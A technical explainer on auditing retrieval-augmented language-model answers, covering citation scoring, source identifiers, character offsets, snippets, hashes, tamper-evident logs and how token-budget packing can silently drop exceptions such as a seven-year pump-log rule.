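# Evidence packages for language-model answers: keeping source identifiers, offsets and snippets for audit

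## Evidence packages and the questions an audit asks

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from the question and those passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever compared the question with 21 million 100-word blocks of Wikipedia and passed the closest matches to a generator, which wrote the answer. Part of the appeal was that people could inspect the evidence. An editor can read a document index, correct it or replace it with a newer edition, whereas nobody can easily read or correct what a language model has stored in its numerical parameters.

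An auditor who doubts an answer needs to compare it with the passages behind it. But many systems reduce the retrieved text before the language model sees it, and the link back to the source can be lost in the process. An evidence package is the reduced set of source passages that the answering model receives, each with a record of where it came from.

### From source document to checked answer

The process starts with a specific version of a source document. Software splits the document into segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and gives each one a stable identifier. For each question, the retriever selects segments that look relevant, and a selection step may rank them again and drop the weaker ones. A packer then fits the remaining segments into a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For each entry in the package, the packer keeps the exact wording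 (the snippet), the segment's identifier, its position in the source and a few other fields. The answering model reads the package and writes an answer, attaching the label of the cited entry to each statement. Finally, a person or a program checks the answer by following each label to its entry, and the entry to the source.

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a similar pipeline to compare compressors, the components that shorten text. One of them was a summariser, which writes new sentences instead of copying old ones. In one example with the summariser, the answering model was asked how many state parks Virginia has. It replied that there are 34 and cited document 1. Document 1 gives that number, but it is the summariser's own output and has no link to any retrieved sentence. The figure may well be right, but an auditor can't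 confirm it from the citation and must search the original passages for a match. Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with such system-generated text as support from the original sources.

### Why systems shorten what they retrieve

The early reason for using summaries or snippets was limited space. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with a model whose input limit was about 4,000 tokens, which left room for five 100-word passages. On one of their question sets, the top five passages covered only 56.8% of the answers. Summaries or extracted snippets were about a sixth as long as the passages, so more of them could fit.

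Models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so space matters much less, but cost and delay still matter. *EnComp* (2026), which presents a sentence-selection method, lists token use, latency and the irrelevant detail brought in by repeated retrieval as reasons for compression.

Accuracy is probably the better argument today. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on generated documents. Some questions were about entities that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was fabricated. The best model fabricated answers 1.19% of the time with 32,000 tokens of documents. Fabrication nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model was above 10% at 200,000. Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, so these figures do not track a fixed group. The models tested are older ones, such as Llama 3.1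 and DeepSeek V3, but newer models show the same tendency. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 both lost accuracy on a long-document benchmark once the input passed 16,000 tokens, and in a separate test both made least use of evidence near the middle of the input.

The cause may be competing passages rather than length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which five small models, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, looked up a value in a text padded with one of two kinds of filler. With neutral filler, four of the five models stayed at 97% accuracy or better up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them held that level up to 32,000. With filler statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond. If larger models behave similarly, a packer helps most by removing passages that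 compete with the evidence. Removing them complicates an audit, because a passage that resembles the evidence but gives a different value could be either a distraction or a real contradiction that the reader ought to see.

### Five questions

An audit of an answer asks five things:

1. **Finding:** can the auditor locate the cited passage?
2. **Support:** does the passage support the claim?
3. **Influence:** did the passage affect the answer?
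4. **Omission:** did the system leave relevant evidence out?
5. **Source accuracy:** is the source right?

Finding the cited record is the easiest part of the audit to automate. A program can compare the labels in the answer with the entries in the package and reject any label that has no match. *ECHO* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes such a check and warns that a valid citation does not prove that the cited record implies every claim attached to it.

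*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual standard for support, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The system must supply, along with a statement s, an identified part P of a body of sources. The statement meets the standard if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Many sentences in an answer need a rewrite before anyone can apply this test. For example, "He was 25 years old" is unclear outside its conversation, so the judge first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Suppose P gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. P doesn't mention his age, but a listener can work it out from the dates, so the statement passes. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail a whole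 output if even one slight detail lacked support in the source.

Whether a source influenced the answer is a separate question, because a language model may be able to produce the answer without it. Lewis and colleagues found that on one question set, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its parameters and then searched for a document that supported it. The output is the same either way, so an experimenter has to intervene to tell the two apart, for instance by removing the document and running the model again.

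Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything.

From here on, an answer is called grounded if the supplied evidence supports its claims and the model drew them from that evidence. This follows Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation, which requires the cited document to be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have a causal effect on it. Others use the term more loosely. Mody, for example, calls a score "grounded" when it measures only support.

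Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. The same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. Their contributive sources are training documents, and testing whether a document contributed means comparing the model with one trained without it. The comparison is much easier for an evidence package, because the experimenter only has to remove a passage from the input.

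Omission is the hardest of the five to notice from the answer alone. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), the selection step picked text containing the answer for 221 of 250 answerable questions, but the packer then dropped that text in 118 of those cases, so the answering model never saw it. A repaired packer with an 8,000-token budget kept all 221. The count relies on string matching, so a short answer such as "6" also matches inside "16", but a stricter whole-word count gave a similar loss, 130 of 219. Nobody tested whether the repair improved the answers. An auditor can catch this kind of loss only if the system lists what it excluded, as the packer in *ECHO* does when the budget forces something out. Omission also matters when the cited evidence is good. Worledge and colleagues mention claims about how well a drug works, where a reader may need all the relevant studies rather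 than one favourable study.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately designed the AIS standard to avoid judging whether a statement is true, and they leave source quality to other measures. An answer can therefore be supported by the document it cites and still be false, because the document is false.

The answers to the five questions can differ within the same system. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,405 questions that each require several documents. They scored the answers, and separately scored whether the cited documents were the ones the benchmark marks as necessary. The citation score averaged 71.55% and answer accuracy was 53.53%. Some of that gap probably comes from strict answer matching, which can mark a correct paraphrase wrong. Even so, good citations did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

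### An older version of the problem

Database researchers separated some of these questions well before language models were used to answer questions. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the source data that influenced the existence of a result (why-provenance) from the location the result's data came from (where-provenance). A later notion, how-provenance, describes how the source records combined.

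Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain where-, why- and how-provenance with a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query for agencies that run boat trips returns BayTours and its phone number. The where-provenance of the number is the cell in the agency table that the query copied it from. The why-provenance lists the sets of rows that are each enough to put BayTours in the result. One set is its agency row plus a boat trip to Santa Cruz, and the other is its agency row plus a boat trip to Monterey. How-provenance is written as a polynomial. In another query on the same data, one result has the polynomial t₁² + t₁·t₃, which means it can be derived either by using row t₁ twice or by joining t₁ with t₃.

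Identifiers and offsets (the start and end positions of a passage in its source) do for a text passage roughly what where-provenance does for a table cell. The analogy is weaker for tracing which sources influenced an answer. A database query is an explicit program, so software can work out which rows mattered. Cheney and colleagues show that the result alone is not enough for this, using two queries that always return the same rows but copy an agency's name from different tables. A language model has no such query to read, so tests of influence have to rely on experiments.

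### Scoring support: entailment, recall and precision

Researchers usually automate the support question with an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Its output can be written as φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the model predicts entailment and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues built two scores on this function for their benchmark, ALCE, and later work has largely kept them.

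Citation recall for a statement is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is the average over its statements. Despite the name, citation recall does not measure whether the answer cites all the relevant evidence, so it does not address omission.

Citation precision is meant to detect irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the statement by itself but the statement's other cited passages together do. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its statement has recall 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

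Take the statement about George Harrison's age, with two citations. Passage A gives his birth date and the album's release date. Passage B says that he played lead guitar for the Beatles. Together they entail the statement, so recall is 1. A entails the statement alone, so A scores 1. B does not entail it, and A still does when B is gone, so B is irrelevant and scores 0. Precision is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Other relations between A and B give other results:

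| What the passages entail | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A entails the statement, B adds nothing | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and B each entail the statement alone | 1 | 1 |
| Only A and B together entail it | 1 | 1 |
| A and B together do not entail it | 0 | 0 |

The second row is deliberate, since writers often cite more than one source for an important claim and Gao and colleagues did not want to punish that. They acknowledge that the rule gives no credit for partial support. If B gave only the release date, it would support half of the claim but still score 0 when cited alongside A. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects more broadly that the rule may penalise answers with many citations too heavily, and proposes a more lenient definition.

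Small details of the scoring rule change the results. Mody found that an earlier version of the scoring code credited a citation that entailed the statement by itself, even when the joined passages failed the test. Logically, this should rarely happen, but an entailment model can misjudge a longer premise, or an input limit can cut off its end. Correcting the error lowered precision for uncompressed passages on 944 questions from 0.56 to 0.51.

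A useless answer can also easily get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues tried a system that returns the top retrieved passage as its whole answer and cites that passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, so their benchmark also scores fluency and correctness.

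## What each entry records: identifiers, offsets, snippets and versions

An auditor can follow a citation to its source only if the package entry behind it identifies the document, its version and the cited passage. This section and later ones use an invented example in which a company's pump rules consist of two sentences: "Inspection logs must be kept for five years. Logs for pumps installed before 2019 must be kept for seven years." With characters counted from zero and the end position excluded, the first sentence occupies 0–44 and the second 45–111. The space between them is character 44.

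A full entry for the second sentence could look like this:

| Field | Value | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | E2 | The model has nothing short to cite |
| Source identifier | pump-rules | The auditor has to search the whole collection for the wording |
| Version | 3, captured 2 March 2026 | The auditor may compare the answer with a later edition |
| Text hash | SHA-256 hash of version 3's text | A change to the stored text can go unnoticed |
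| Extraction | Plain text, no conversion | Nobody can rebuild the text that the offsets refer to |
| Segment identifier | pump-rules/v3/s2 | The system cannot list which segments it left out |
| Offsets | 45–111, in code points | The auditor cannot tell repeated wording apart |
| Snippet | "Logs for pumps installed before 2019 must be kept for seven years." | A wrong offset can go unnoticed |

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing even one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

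A program can test this entry without judging what the text means. It loads version 3 of the rules, checks that the text still has the recorded hash, and cuts out the characters from 45 up to but not including 111. The entry passes if

text[45:111] = snippet

A pass shows that the snippet is an exact copy of that part of that version, but not that it supports a claim. The test also doesn't check neighbouring sentences, so if the packer drops E2, an answer of "five years" for a pump installed in 2015 can still cite an entry that passes.

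Recording both the offsets and the snippet is useful because they fail in different ways, although a program with the source text can usually work out one from the other. The words "must be kept for" appear in the rules at 16–32 and again at 82–98, so a snippet of those four words does not identify a single place. Offsets do, but they don't show whether the source text has changed since they were recorded.

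Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, describe a Brazilian medicine information system that keeps many of these fields. For the painkiller Novalgina, it stores five versions of the official leaflet, dated from February 2024 to January 2026. Each has its own identifier, capture date and SHA-256 hash, and a flag marks the current one. New versions never overwrite old ones, so an auditor can see when the regulator added a warning. Their worked example of an entry identifies the leaflet and the section but gives no character offsets, so a checker has to read the section to find the supporting words.

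The same system has a record type for questions that a leaflet does not address, such as whether patients with a certain enzyme deficiency can safely take the drug. Offsets cannot represent a missing answer because there is no passage to point to.

### How offsets break

The simplest cause is an edit. If the company changes "five" to "ten" in the first sentence, the text becomes one character shorter and the second sentence moves to 44–110. A program that applies the old offsets then gets "ogs for pumps installed before 2019 must be kept for seven years." Python doesn't raise an error when a slice runs past the end of a text, but comparing the result with the snippet reveals the problem.

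An edit that keeps the text the same length is more dangerous. If the company changes "five" to "nine", every offset still falls on a sentence boundary. An auditor who has only the offsets will read "nine years" and may conclude that the model misread the rule. The stored snippet shows that the source changed.

Segment identifiers have a similar weakness when they are serial numbers. If a new version of the splitting software treats the document's heading as a segment, the old s1 becomes s2, and an existing citation to s2 leads to the wrong rule. The identifier in the table includes the document version, but that is not enough if the operator splits the same version again with different software. A safer system never reuses an identifier or also records the version of the splitting software.

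A PDF mainly describes where to draw characters on a page, so extraction software has to reconstruct the reading order, spaces and line breaks. When a word is split across two lines, one tool may keep the hyphen and line break while another joins the halves. If "installed" is split this way and the tool keeps both characters, the second sentence of the pump rules ends at 113 rather than 111, even though nobody edited the PDF. Page headers, footnotes and columns can shift the text much further. The offsets therefore refer to the output of a particular extraction tool, so the entry should record the tool's name and version.

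Unicode, the standard that assigns a number (a code point) to each character, allows some characters to be written in more than one way. The letter "é" can be one code point, or a plain "e" followed by a second code point for the accent. Both look identical on screen, but the second form is longer, so all later offsets differ by one. Normalisation converts a text to one of the two forms. This prevents the mismatch if the system normalises the text before computing any offsets or hashes, but normalising it later causes a mismatch.

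Even when two programs have exactly the same text, they may count it differently. Suppose someone puts a wrench emoji and a space in front of the pump rules:

| What the program counts | Length of the emoji | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | 1 | 47–113 |
| UTF-16 units | 2 | 48–114 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 4 | 50–116 |

An entry should record the unit its offsets are counted in, because programming languages index text differently. Python counts code points, JavaScript counts UTF-16 units, and some other languages count bytes. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* provides the same citation parser in Python and JavaScript, and both versions return the start and end of each citation marker in an answer. If a Python server passes these offsets to a JavaScript web page, the position of a marker will be off by one for each emoji before it that is a single code point but takes two UTF-16 units.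 Tests on English documents will rarely expose this error.

### Repairing a broken offset

People who annotate web pages faced this problem before retrieval-augmented generation existed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard for attaching notes to parts of web documents, which defines several kinds of selector that describe how to find a passage. A text position selector records start and end positions, counted in code points from zero with the end excluded. Another selector uses byte positions. A text quote selector records the exact wording and some of the text just before it (the prefix) and after it (the suffix). The standard describes positions as "very brittle" when a document changes, and it allows several selectors for the same passage so that at least one will probably still work.

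With both kinds of selector, a program can repair many broken offsets. It first tries the stored position. If the text there does not match the snippet, it searches the rest of the document for the snippet. A single match gives the new position. If there are several matches, the program can use the prefix and suffix to choose between them. For example, the prefix "before 2019 " identifies the second occurrence of "must be kept for".

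After the change from "five" to "ten", this procedure finds the second pump sentence at 44–110 and repairs its entry. It finds no match for the old first sentence, so the program should report that entry as unresolved. A search that allowed small differences would match the old sentence to the new ten-year rule, which has nearly the same wording but contradicts it. Near matches are useful as suggestions to a human auditor, but letting a program accept them would be risky.

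Two of the W3C's rules suit annotation better than audit. If a quotation and its surrounding text match several passages, the standard recommends treating all of them as selected. If two selectors for one passage point to different text, the software must pick one. An auditor would rather know about the disagreement, since it may be the first sign that the source has changed.

Repairing an entry also changes its link from declared provenance, which the system recorded when it made the entry, to recovered provenance, which a program found later by searching for matching text. The repaired link shows where the wording is now. Overwriting the old offsets destroys the record of where the model's evidence came from, so it is better to add the new position alongside them.

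Keeping the old version avoids most of this work. The W3C standard lets an annotation record the date of the source, a link to a saved copy, and the software that displayed it. In one of its examples, a reader annotates a PDF that a browser has converted to HTML, and the annotation records the conversion library and its version number. Selectors can also work in stages, for instance by finding a paragraph and then a phrase inside it, so that edits elsewhere in the document don't break the reference.

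The operator may not be allowed to store some snippets. The standard notes that quoting selectors copy text, which can be a problem for copyrighted sources, and suggests using positions instead for documents that are static and restricted. For such a source, the entry could keep the offsets and a hash of the snippet. Anyone with lawful access to the document could still run the test, but nobody could repair the entry by searching for the snippet's wording.

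### Citation formats in current use

Several model providers now return citations as structured data. The table compares the formats in Anthropic's *Citations*, Cohere's *RAG Citations* and the documentation for OpenAI's file search tool, which searches files a developer has uploaded.

| Format | Source identifier | Position in the source | Source wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plain text | The document's place in the request | Characters, from 0 | Exact quotation |
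| Anthropic, PDF | The document's place in the request | Pages, from 1 | Exact quotation |
| Anthropic, custom blocks | The document's place in the request | Blocks, from 0 | Exact quotation |
| Cohere | The developer's own identifier, or an automatic one such as doc:0 | None | The document as the developer supplied it |
| OpenAI, file search | File identifier and file name | None | None |

None of these formats has its own field for the version or hash of the source, so the system that builds the package has to keep them.

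Anthropic's plain-text format comes closest to the entry described above, but its positions refer to the text in the request. If a packer sends only the second pump sentence, a citation to it will give the position 0–66, and the program has to add 45 to get the position in the source. With several snippets in one document, it needs a separate correction for each. A citation can also include the space after a sentence, as in Anthropic's example, where the text is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the first citation covers 0–20. By the same rule, the first pump sentence would occupy 0–45 instead of 0–44, and an exact comparison with the stored snippet would fail because of the extra space.

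For an evidence package, Anthropic's custom blocks are probably the better choice. The developer can supply each entry as one block, so the block number in a citation identifies the entry's full record. PDF citations give only page numbers, and the end page is exclusive, so a passage on page 5 has start page 5 and end page 6.

Cohere's citations have fields named "start" and "end" as well, but these are positions in the answer. In its example, the model writes "The tallest penguins are the Emperor penguins" and the citation covers "Emperor penguins", at 29–45. The source sentence is "Emperor penguins are the tallest." A program that mistakenly applied 29–45 to the source would extract "est." and might not raise an error. Cohere returns the supplied document with the citation, so an auditor can find the evidence more easily if each document is a short snippet than if it is a long report.

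OpenAI's file search citation contains a file identifier, a file name and a number called "index". OpenAI has explained that number in two different ways. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, an OpenAI engineer who had worked on the feature said it is the place in the answer where the citation belongs. OpenAI's reference for its Ruby library describes it as the file's position in a list of files. The engineer's explanation better fits the example in the documentation, where the values are 992 and 1,176 and all the citations are to a single file.

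In that example, two citations at position 992 are identical, so an auditor cannot tell whether they stand for two different passages of the file. The search results include the text of each retrieved chunk, as a developer shows in *File Search Annotations reference a file rather than a chunk*, but the citation refers only to the file. An operator who wants to audit such answers therefore has to save the search results as well. Even then, an auditor can only infer which of several chunks in the same file a statement came from. Google Cloud's format avoids this problem by connecting the generated text to individual retrieved chunks.

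The retrieval-augmented generation track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, distributes its web documents in segments. Each segment has an identifier derived from its document's identifier, along with start and end character offsets. Segments are ten sentences long and a new one begins every five sentences, so most sentences appear in two segments. Two citations with different segment identifiers can therefore point to the same sentence. A reader can avoid counting it as two pieces of evidence by comparing the offsets, which show the overlap.

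### Why the program should issue identifiers

A language model that writes its own references can invent plausible file names and page numbers. It is also unreliable at counting characters and computing hashes. The program should therefore create every identifier before the model runs and give the model only short labels to repeat. After the model answers, the program looks up each label and fills in the rest of the record.

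OpenAI's citation guide recommends having the model write a source identifier and the system work out the precise location for display, because mixing the two too early tends to cause more formatting errors. The guide's suggested instructions also forbid the model to invent identifiers or line ranges. OpenAI recommends citing blocks of text by default, since line ranges are harder for models.

Under the guide, a source should keep the same identifier from one run to the next. But the guide's recommended labels, such as "turn0file1", depend on the order of the tool calls in a conversation, so the same document can easily get a different label the next day. This is harmless if the program stores a table mapping each temporary label to a permanent source identifier, version and segment. If it stores only the answer with its labels, the citations become useless once the conversation's records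 are gone.

Software can also make invented labels impossible. The programming library citeformer gives OpenAI's models an output schema that lists the permitted source numbers, and the provider rejects a response with any other number. With models that run locally, the library blocks the tokens that would form an unlisted number. Anthropic's software converts the model's output into quotations and positions, and Anthropic promises that citations will never point to a document or location that the developer did not supply.

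These measures guarantee that each citation points to an existing source, but a model limited to E1 and E2 can still wrongly cite E1 for the seven-year rule. A closed list can even cause bad citations if the schema requires a source for every statement, because the model has to choose one when none fits. The list should therefore include a "no source" option.

The same principle applies to other fields used in an audit. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Liu describes a personal assistant that must not reveal one person's information to another. Ordinary code labels each memory with the people who were present, as identified by the messaging service, and does not store the memory if it cannot determine who they were. Liu treats the model and all stored text as untrusted. Evidence packages need the same caution. A retrieved document may contain text that looks like a label or a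 version number, so the program should take these values from its own records, never from the document's text.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Someone who can edit the file that holds the entry could replace both the snippet and the source text, recompute the hash, and leave an entry that passes every test. Guarding against this requires a copy of a hash that the person cannot change.

A manifest is a list of the documents or files in a collection with their hashes. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes one for regulated industries that records each document's identifier, version hash, licence and trust level. The design, untested at publication, combines the list into a Merkle tree. Software hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator publishes the root with a timestamp. To prove later that a cited document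 was on the list, the operator supplies the document's hash and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the root. In an ordinary Merkle tree of 65,536 documents, about the maximum that Le Ray suggests, this takes 16 neighbouring hashes. Le Ray uses a variant that can also prove that a document was absent from the list. This could help when an auditor asks why an answer omitted a document, since the retriever is not at fault if the collection did not contain it.

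A digital signature adds the identity of whoever sealed the record. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Le Ray's design, every answer comes with a signed receipt that lists the evidence and the checks it passed. To protect privacy, the receipt by default contains hashes and selectors instead of the source text. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, use signatures for a whole piece of work, such as an investment proposal delivered with its supporting records. Each package has a manifest of file hashes and signatures from the producer and the approver. The hashes matched in all four of their test packages, but Rhodes and Kang did not check whether the signing keys belonged to authorised people. Without that check, a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed those bytes.

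Intact records can still be hard to use. One of Rhodes and Kang's packages held Apple's financial data, with many nearly identical figures for different periods and filings. A small offline model answered none of the 40 questions about individual records, while a larger hosted system answered all of them. The small model's selection software could not reliably match the dates in a question to the right row. For data like this, an entry needs separate fields for the reporting period, filing and unit, because the number alone is rarely enough to identify the record.

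An append-only log can also protect the order of the steps that led to an answer. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that records events such as loading a source, retrieving a passage and producing an output. Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so an auditor can trace a conclusion back to its sources. Each event's hash covers the event's content, its position in the log and the previous event's hash. If someone edits an old event, its hash no longer matches, and recomputing that hash breaks the link from the next event. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 random trials, and the library detected every change. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from the design, so the trials mainly show that the code works as intended.

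An attacker who controls the storage could get around this by recomputing every hash after the altered event. Nakrani proposes, as future work, regularly sending the latest hash to an independent service. This would also help against the simpler attack of cutting events off the end of the chain. Deleting an event from the middle breaks the link to the next event, but cutting events off the end leaves a shorter chain whose links are all valid. An auditor can detect the cut only by knowing how long the log was or what its last hash should be.

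With an outside copy of the hash, an auditor can show that the record has not changed since it was sealed, but not what happened before then. Nakrani assumes that the software records events accurately. If a faulty packer stores the wrong snippet, the log will preserve the mistake. An auditor can catch that error by comparing the snippet with the text between its offsets, if the operator has kept the source version. Neither check can detect errors in an authentic source document.

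## Choosing and packing evidence under a token budget

An entry can pass every one of these tests and still mislead, because the tests do not cover what the packer left out. The packer has to leave something out whenever the retrieved segments take more tokens than the budget allows. *CURATOR* (2026), which presents a model for scoring evidence, sets out the task as follows. Each candidate segment i costs cᵢ tokens, and the packer chooses a set S such that

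Σ cᵢ ≤ B, summed over the segments in S,

where B is the budget. The aim is to keep as much of the supporting evidence as possible. The packer doesn't know which segments support the right answer, so it has to rely on a relevance score.

### The packing procedure

Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-Bench*, compared several ways of selecting evidence. For the search-based ones they cut documents into chunks of 512 tokens, each sharing 64 tokens with the next. The steps below largely follow their routine, plus an omission record like the one in *ECHO*:

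1. Score each retrieved segment against the question and sort the segments by score.
2. Go down the list, adding segments until the next one would exceed the budget.
3. Merge chosen segments that overlap in the source. Chunks covering tokens 0–512 and 448–960 become one passage of 960 tokens instead of two copies totalling 1,024. The packer can spend the 64 tokens it saves on the next segment.
4. Put the passages back in source order, so that a sentence beginning with "However" comes after the sentence it qualifies.
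5. Count the tokens of the finished text, including labels and headings. If the total is too high, remove the lowest-ranked segment.
6. Record the identifier, rank and cost of every segment left out, and the reason.

In step 2, the packer could instead skip a segment that doesn't fit and try shorter ones further down. That fills more of the budget, but it can include a short segment ranked 40th and leave out the one ranked 9th. Pardawala and colleagues stop at the first segment that doesn't fit, which also makes the omissions easy to describe as everything below a certain rank.

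The count in step 5 should use the answering model's tokenizer, since tokenizers divide the same text differently. *TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a packer for web pages. The packer counts the tokens in each table row, and adds those in the table's title and column headers to the count for the first row chosen from that table.

Ranking by score alone favours long segments. Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. Segment A scores 10 and takes all 100, while B and C score 6 each and take 50 each. Ranking by score selects A, for a total of 10, but ranking by score per token selects B and C, for a total of 12. Ranking by score per token can also go wrong. A 10-token segment that scores 2 has a better ratio than A, so the packer adds it first and A no longer fits. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) compares the finished selection with the best single segment and keeps whichever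 scores higher.

Bala's scoring also rewards segments that cover different words of the question and come from different documents. One test used a 3-billion-parameter model, a budget of only 160 tokens, and 500 questions that need facts from several documents. Bala's method produced answers that matched the reference exactly 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.1% for a simpler hand-tuned rule and 30.6% for plain ranking. In most other settings, the simpler rule did about as well as Bala's method.

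Another common refinement penalises repetition. At each step, *AdaGReS* (2025) adds the segment x with the largest gain:

gain(x) = α · sim(q, x) − β · Σ sim(x, c), summed over the segments c already chosen

Here q is the question, sim measures similarity, and α and β are weights. The packer adds one segment at a time because finding the best set is NP-hard, and an exact search would take too long with a realistic number of candidates.

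### When the packer drops an exception

Suppose an employee asks how long to keep the inspection logs of a pump installed in 2015. The ranker puts the five-year rule first because it is the only sentence that contains the phrase "inspection logs". Say the rule takes 10 tokens, the seven-year exception for pumps installed before 2019 takes 15, and 20 tokens are left in the budget. Adding the rule leaves only 10 tokens, too few for the exception. The model answers "five years" and cites the rule, but the correct answer is seven.

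The citation is sound. The snippet matches its offsets, the source is authentic and current, and the general rule does imply five years for this pump, so citation recall and precision are both 1. The answer is also grounded, because the model drew it from the cited sentence, but it is still wrong. An auditor can find the error from the omission record, which lists pump-rules/v3/s2 as dropped for lack of space, or by reading the source around the cited sentence.

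Even with a larger budget, a packer that penalises repetition may leave out an exception, because exceptions tend to repeat the wording of their rules. Suppose the rule is already packed, and each remaining sentence's gain is α times its similarity to the question minus β times its similarity to the rule, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. An exception with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 has a gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A sentence about who signs the logs, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1, has a gain of 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the packer adds it first.

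*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an insurance system that tells an officer a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). One possible cause of this error is that the exclusion clause never reached the model, which then answered faithfully from an incomplete context. The text recommends checking whether the context contained what the answer needed before judging whether the answer was faithful to it. If the context was incomplete, the fault lies in retrieval. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers whose causes were known, this rule identified the cause 91% of the time. Applying it in practice requires someone to know what a complete context would contain.

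With real regulations, retrieval may miss the exception before packing begins. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) tested retrieval on 231 questions about Korean research-funding rules. Many of the questions need a rule together with its exceptions and the provisions it refers to. The best method returned all the needed provisions in its top ten results for 45.9% of the questions. It did so for 10.5% of the hardest group, conditional questions that usually span several documents.

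A model could still avoid the error by detecting that its evidence is incomplete. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on Korean fire-safety law, each of which needs two linked provisions. One question depends on the meaning of "floor area", which a different decree defines. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the right choice was "cannot be answered", but models often picked a specific answer. Models adapted to the legal domain were more likely to do so. The pump example is probably harder, because the five-year rule reads as complete, whereas an undefined term leaves a visible gap.

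### Packing a passage with its dependencies

*ECHO* specifies a packer that treats a passage and its supporting material as one unit. For each candidate u, the evidence closure Γ(u) contains u's original sources and whatever else someone would need to verify it. The packer solves

maximise Σ xᵤ · U(u), subject to Σ xᵤ · tokens(Γ(u)) ≤ B

where U(u) is the usefulness of u for the question, and xᵤ is 1 if the packer selects u and 0 otherwise. The package is the union of the selected closures. If a closure doesn't fit, the packer may leave all of it out, but it may not keep a conclusion and drop the required support.

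If the closure of the five-year rule includes the exception, adding the rule takes 25 tokens. If only 20 tokens are left, neither sentence goes in, and the model should report insufficient evidence instead of answering. If 25 are left, both go in and the model can answer "seven years". Whether the evidence is complete also depends on the question. In *ECHO*, counting requires the whole set of items without duplicates, and calculating a duration requires both endpoints.

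The constraint is stricter than necessary when closures share passages. Suppose another 10-token sentence also depends on the exception. Its closure is also 25 tokens, so the formula counts 50, although the three sentences together take only 35. With a budget of 40, the formula would reject a selection that fits. Counting tokens after merging the closures avoids this. *ECHO* presents the formula as a specification and does not claim that its working packer finds the best solution. It also does not test how much this kind of packing alone improves answers.

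Finding the dependencies is harder. *ECHO* manages an agent's memory and can record a link whenever it revises a fact. With ordinary documents, someone has to identify the links. Ju and Lee extracted them automatically because Korean regulations refer to one another in standard phrases such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree". The five-year rule contains no such phrase, so the same method would miss its exception. Keeping short sections whole is a crude safeguard, and it uses more tokens. For the most important documents, an operator could have people mark the exceptions by hand.

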